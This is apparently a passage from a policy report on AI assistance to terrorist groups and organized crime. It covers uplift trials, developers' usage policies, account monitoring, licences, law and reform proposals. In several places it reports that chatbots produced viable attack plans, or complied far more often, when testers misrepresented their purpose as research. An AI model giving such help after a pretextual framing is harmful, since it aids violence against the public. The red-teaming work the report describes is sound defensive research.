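None of the three tests had a comparison group of people attempting the same task without AI. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore describes such trials as a direct measure of the extra help a model gives.

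In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This result qualifies the three chatbot tests, because it shows that access to a knowledgeable model doesn't automatically lead to success in the laboratory.

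However, a trial can find "no significant difference" even when there is a moderate one. A trial with 153 people in two roughly equal groups would detect a rise from 20% to 26%, as in the invented example, only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would require around 770 people in each group.

The trial also provides little evidence about conventional attacks by organizations. Laboratory biology depends on hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text, whereas planning a route or translating a manual mostly requires information. The participants were novices, while a group can give the AI to its most capable members, who can then advise the others. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result doesn't rule out greater uplift from those on sale in late 2026.

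Results may differ even among unconventional weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that some findings in an evaluation met or approached the threshold for material uplift, most notably for radiological weapons. It recommends that future trials recruit non-experts who resemble realistic attackers, limit resources realistically and set the criteria for success in advance.

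A trial of groups could follow that advice without involving weapons. Teams could repair an unfamiliar machine or organize a complicated delivery, half using AI and half using manuals and the web. The trial would not reproduce the pressure of a real plot, but it would measure whether teams get more done with AI, which is what matters most here.

### Organized crime

The case for uplift is easier to make for fraud than for terrorism because fraud depends much more on volume. Suppose a scam team can keep up 1,000 conversations a month and 1% of the targets pay, so it has ten victims a month. If AI lets the team handle 3,000 conversations but doesn't make it more persuasive, that number rises to 30. A terrorist cell that wants one attack to succeed gains far less from doing everything three times as often.

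Mistakes also harm fraudsters less, because a clumsy message loses one target among thousands, while a faulty instruction can kill the person who follows it. Each new language lets a team target another population, as in the task scam that OpenAI described.

The best alternatives to these tools are fairly good, though. Machine translation existed long before chatbots, and a compound that forces trafficked people to work has less to gain from saving labour than an ordinary business. For both the task scam and the Hong Kong romance scam, there is no comparison with a similar gang that had no AI.

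Criminals don't depend entirely on commercial chatbots. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models derived from open ones and notes that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on such models. The figure counts available models, many of which may have few users or only harmless ones.

Glazzard and colleagues think that AI misuse by organized criminal networks may be a far greater risk than AI-enabled terrorism, but they also say that criminals' adoption of AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. Both could be true, because fraud could grow by a third without any change in who commits it or how. If police seized the financial records of a scam compound that adopted AI partway through its life, they could better estimate AI's effect by comparing the takings per worker before and after.

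## How do developers forbid such help, and can they enforce it?

Large developers generally forbid using their AI for terrorism, but few of their policies clearly rule out ordinary help to a terrorist organization, and none of the policies compared here mentions organized crime. Developers can catch some users, especially those who state a violent aim or use one account long enough for a pattern to appear. They can do very little about someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

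### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, comes closest to a rule based on who receives the help. It bans inciting, facilitating or promoting terrorism, and separately bans "material support" for organizations or individuals associated with terrorism, violent extremism or hateful behaviour. Anthropic doesn't define material support, but on a plain reading the rule forbids even making a spreadsheet to track a terrorist cell's dues. The rule may also be too broad. Read literally, it could forbid helping a social worker draft a job application for a former Boko Haram member, which Anthropic presumably doesn't intend.

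OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid using its services for "terrorism or violence" and for illicit activities, but do not mention groups. The wording leaves open whether doing a terrorist cell's bookkeeping counts as using ChatGPT for terrorism, though a reviewer could reasonably decide that it does. OpenAI has been more specific about propaganda. In 2025, its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* barred content "glorifying terrorism or terrorist organizations".

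Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism. The company behind Grok, formerly xAI, forbids "pro-terrorist activities" (SpaceXSI, 2026), which presumably covers praise as well as practical help. The company is named SpaceXSI in its own policy and SpaceXAI in the GAO report.

| Developer | What it forbids | Does it mention helping groups? | Exceptions |
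|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting terrorism | Yes, as "material support" | None specific to terrorism |
| OpenAI | Terrorism or violence | No | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Google | Content that facilitates terrorism | No | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or a substantial public benefit |
| SpaceXSI | "Pro-terrorist activities" | No | Official testers and people with written consent may bypass safeguards |

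None of the four policies defines a terrorist group or refers to a government list, so each company's staff must decide which groups count. All four cover organized crime by prohibiting acts such as fraud. The Myanmar scam centre's use of ChatGPT to write fraudulent messages would break all four policies, but its requests for help assigning desks might not clearly break any of them.

Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have released open-weight models, for which the licence matters more than the rules of a chatbot service. Meta's licences for its Llama models have forbidden "violence or terrorism" since 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid, including terrorism and human trafficking, closely matched the rules in the model's licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence,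 which puts no limits on what people use the software for. DeepSeek's public chatbot is subject to Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, that forbid generating content that promotes terrorism or extremism.

Google makes the most generous allowance for research and journalism, but says only that it "may" grant exceptions. Anthropic mentions journalism only in its rules on surveillance. It offers vetted access for people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its policy names no such programme for terrorism researchers. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", which could rule out independent tests like the one Tech Against Terrorism ran. The same policy allows evaluation and benchmarking, so the scope of the ban is unclear.

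### Following one account

Suppose a member of a terrorist cell opens a chatbot account. Over three weeks, the member asks for a dues spreadsheet, a translated leaflet, advice on hiding a membership list, and finally help planning an attack.

The model will probably answer the first request and may well answer the next two. It is most likely to refuse the last one. The user can then reword the request, and the company can treat the refused request as a reason to review the account.

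OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan content and behaviour for signs of a violation, using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), blocklists and other tools. OpenAI acknowledges that messages that seem harmless on their own may form a concerning pattern across conversations, and says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize such patterns.

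When very few accounts belong to terrorist groups, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to terrorist groups, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag 90 terrorist accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. At 20 minutes per review, checking them all would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

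Now suppose the company reviews an account only after two separate flags. If the flags are independent, 81 real accounts and about ten innocent ones remain, so nearly nine in ten reviews find a real group. Actual flags are not independent, because a historian of terrorism will set off the detector repeatedly. The gain would therefore be smaller, but it still gives developers a reason to watch accounts as well as messages.

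At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged activity in context. If they find a serious enough violation, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Google's process sounds more gradual. According to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, confirmed violators get a notice, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their access to the AI product or their whole Google account. Anthropic can warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic also says that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

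Safeguards can trigger as designed and still fail, as they did on all four platforms in the covert test described in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

A user banned by one company can also switch to another. Boko Haram's units could do this because they had accounts on several platforms. Companies have some ways to warn each other. Several large technology companies share a database of hashes, digital fingerprints that identify copies of known terrorist images and videos. OpenAI uses hash-matching too, but the method can't detect a newly written leaflet. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek was a member at the time.

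As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The request for help with an attack might meet that threshold, but the spreadsheet and the leaflet almost certainly would not. OpenAI could therefore close the account of a group's bookkeeper without notifying the police.

The threshold for alerting police has been disputed in the case of a lone attacker. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about eight months before the attack. It did not alert police then because it judged that the case did not meet the threshold. By April, OpenAI was describing its criteria as flexible enough to cover users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

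OpenAI's description has no figures for how many accounts it flags, bans or refers to police over terrorism. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the process catches most such users or hardly any.

### Why it is hard to know who is asking

An account gives a company some evidence about its owner, such as an email address, a payment method and an approximate location, but a careful group can disguise all of these. Chow reports that the laptops Boko Haram's trainers brought had VPN software, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. A company could check customers' names against official lists, but this would miss a listed person who used a false name or had an unlisted relative with a bank card sign up for them.

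Even a correct location is weak evidence that a user belongs to an armed group. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that in September Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Anthropic could act on that without knowing whether the users belonged to the Houthis or any other group, because its policy bans weapons development by anyone. If the same users had asked only for help with a payroll, their location would have been a poor reason to ban them, since millions of people in Yemen belong to no armed group.

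A specialist unit may be easier to spot than a single member. A unit that relays questions from dozens of fighters through one account might ask about vehicle repairs, translation and captured radios in the same afternoon. That mixture would be odd for one person, though perhaps not for an aid organization working in the same area.

### What an open-weight licence can do

A licence lets people use a model on certain conditions. If a company breaks them, the developer can withdraw permission and sue. That gives law-abiding businesses a good reason to comply and gives the developer grounds to ask a website to take down a copy that breaks the terms.

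A ban is much harder to enforce against a terrorist group running the model on its own laptop. The developer probably doesn't know that the group has a copy, and a lawsuit would do little to deter people who already risk long prison sentences. Tech Against Terrorism adds that nobody can recall a model once it is in circulation. Such a group can therefore use Meta's models, despite the ban on terrorism, almost as freely as DeepSeek's, which carry no restriction.

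Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorist organizations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms rather than build advanced systems of their own. Stricter enforcement on commercial services would probably push some of these groups towards open-weight models, which limits what better policies can achieve. Enforcement could still be worthwhile if those models are less capable or harder to run, but this benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve.

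### What the law adds

The US ban on material support comes closest to a legal rule based on who receives the help. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the ban could cover training a designated group to use international law for peaceful ends. One of its reasons was that such help frees a group's resources for violence, which is also the main argument for refusing to help a terrorist cell with ordinary tasks such as making a spreadsheet. But the ban applies only if the provider knows that the organization is designated or engages in terrorism, so a developer that found out and kept serving the group would face much greater legal risk than one that never knew.

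Victims can also sue companies for aiding an attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected such a claim against social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used. It held that the companies' general awareness that the group was among their users was not enough to make them liable. An AI developer would no doubt cite that decision, but the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot composes its advice instead of carrying users' posts as Twitter did. For the same reason, courts have not settled whether AI developers are protected by Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

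The EU's regulation on terrorist content requires hosting services to remove such material within an hour of an official order. It applies to services that make users' content available to the public. It clearly covers a leaflet that someone generates and posts on a social network, but probably not a private conversation with a chatbot.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that accompanies it singles out four:

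- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The list does not include routine help to a terrorist or criminal organization, although some of the help such a group wants would fall under one of its four items.

No court appears to have held an AI developer liable under any of these laws for helping a terrorist or criminal group. The closest official action involves a lone suspect who allegedly discussed plans for a deadly shooting at Florida State University with ChatGPT. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation of OpenAI after the shooting, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That investigation would not settle what a developer owes the public when its customer is an organization.

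### Disputes over refusals, lists and privacy

One argument for broad refusals is that a stated purpose is easy to fake, and models in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark complied far more often when a request claimed to be for research. But broad refusals can also block real researchers, who use the same words. Content moderators need to understand propaganda, and a charity that helps people leave extremist groups may need to translate it.

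Vetted access could serve some of these people, but it would probably suit a large university better than a small newsroom in northeast Nigeria. Developers could at least measure how often their models answer questions they should refuse and refuse questions they should answer. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires providers to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. This two-sided test is a good model for other countries, but the standard's list of forbidden questions is a bad one because it includes political content that the Chinese government wants to suppress.

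Government lists of terrorist groups are public and tied to legal duties, and using them spares a company from inventing its own definition of terrorism. But governments disagree about which groups belong on them. The United States lists all of Hezbollah, for example, while the EU in 2013 listed only its military wing. Lists also change with foreign policy. The US removed the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025, after the group's leaders had taken power in Damascus. And the US list of foreign terrorist organizations covers only foreign groups, so a developer that relied on it alone would miss an American neo-Nazi cell. A reasonable compromise is to treat the lists as a minimum and publish a test for unlisted groups based on their conduct.

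The privacy debate has become harder since Tumbler Ridge. Monitoring only individual messages would protect users' privacy better but miss the patterns that reveal a group. To protect privacy, OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and holds them to confidentiality rules. This reduces the harm of a mistaken flag, but a stranger may still read an innocent person's conversations.

Referring a user to the police is riskier than banning them, because an innocent user can appeal against a ban but can't undo a police visit. Some governments also call peaceful opponents terrorists, so a company with users around the world has to decide which police forces to trust. A high threshold for referral protects those users, but it also means missing some warnings. For routine help to a group, with no sign of a planned attack, a ban without a referral seems a defensible default unless the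 company has good evidence of who the user is.

### Company responses and proposed reforms

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports how the four companies responded to the GAO test. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remains, while SpaceXAI promised to continue its efforts with each new model.

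Google's point is fair, since the tests took place in spring 2026 and developers replace their models quickly, but it doesn't show that the newer models would do better. Anthropic's complaint is harder to assess because GAO left specific results and model information out of its report to prevent misuse, although ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. Repeating the test on current models would be more informative than either company's reply.

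Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate safety category and test for it before release. It argues that the security reviews governments now request focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. It also wants developers to test how changing the stated purpose of a request affects a model's response, and to extend refusal training beyond the most recognizable threats. In its benchmark, models refused only about a third of requests about acquiring firearms, a far smaller share than for explosives.

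These proposals are sensible for commercial chatbots. For open-weight models, the organization opposes a ban and prefers measures at the points where people evaluate and distribute them. It asks governments to track the spread of copies that lack safeguards. Pressure on the sites that host such copies could make new ones harder to find, though tracking would not retrieve a copy that a group already has.

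Juelich, whose interviews revealed Boko Haram's AI units, calls on governments and technology companies to act. Her study led to calls for the United States and China to cooperate against terrorist misuse of chatbots. Former members named both American and Chinese products, so if only one country cracked down, such groups could switch to the other's services.

The main proposals in the US Congress so far would gather information rather than impose duties on developers. Representative August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist groups' use of generative AI every year (MeriTalk, *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*). The House passed it in November 2025 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*, 2026), but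 the Senate had not voted on it when Pfluger wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in March 2026.

In that letter, Pfluger (2026) asked GAO how AI had changed what violent extremists can do and efforts to stop them. He also asked how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit extremists' use of AI. The last question may be the most useful, because outsiders know little about what happens after a company refers a user to the authorities.

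Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's covert test, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. She could ask each company how many accounts it banned for terrorism in the past year, and how many of those it reported to police.
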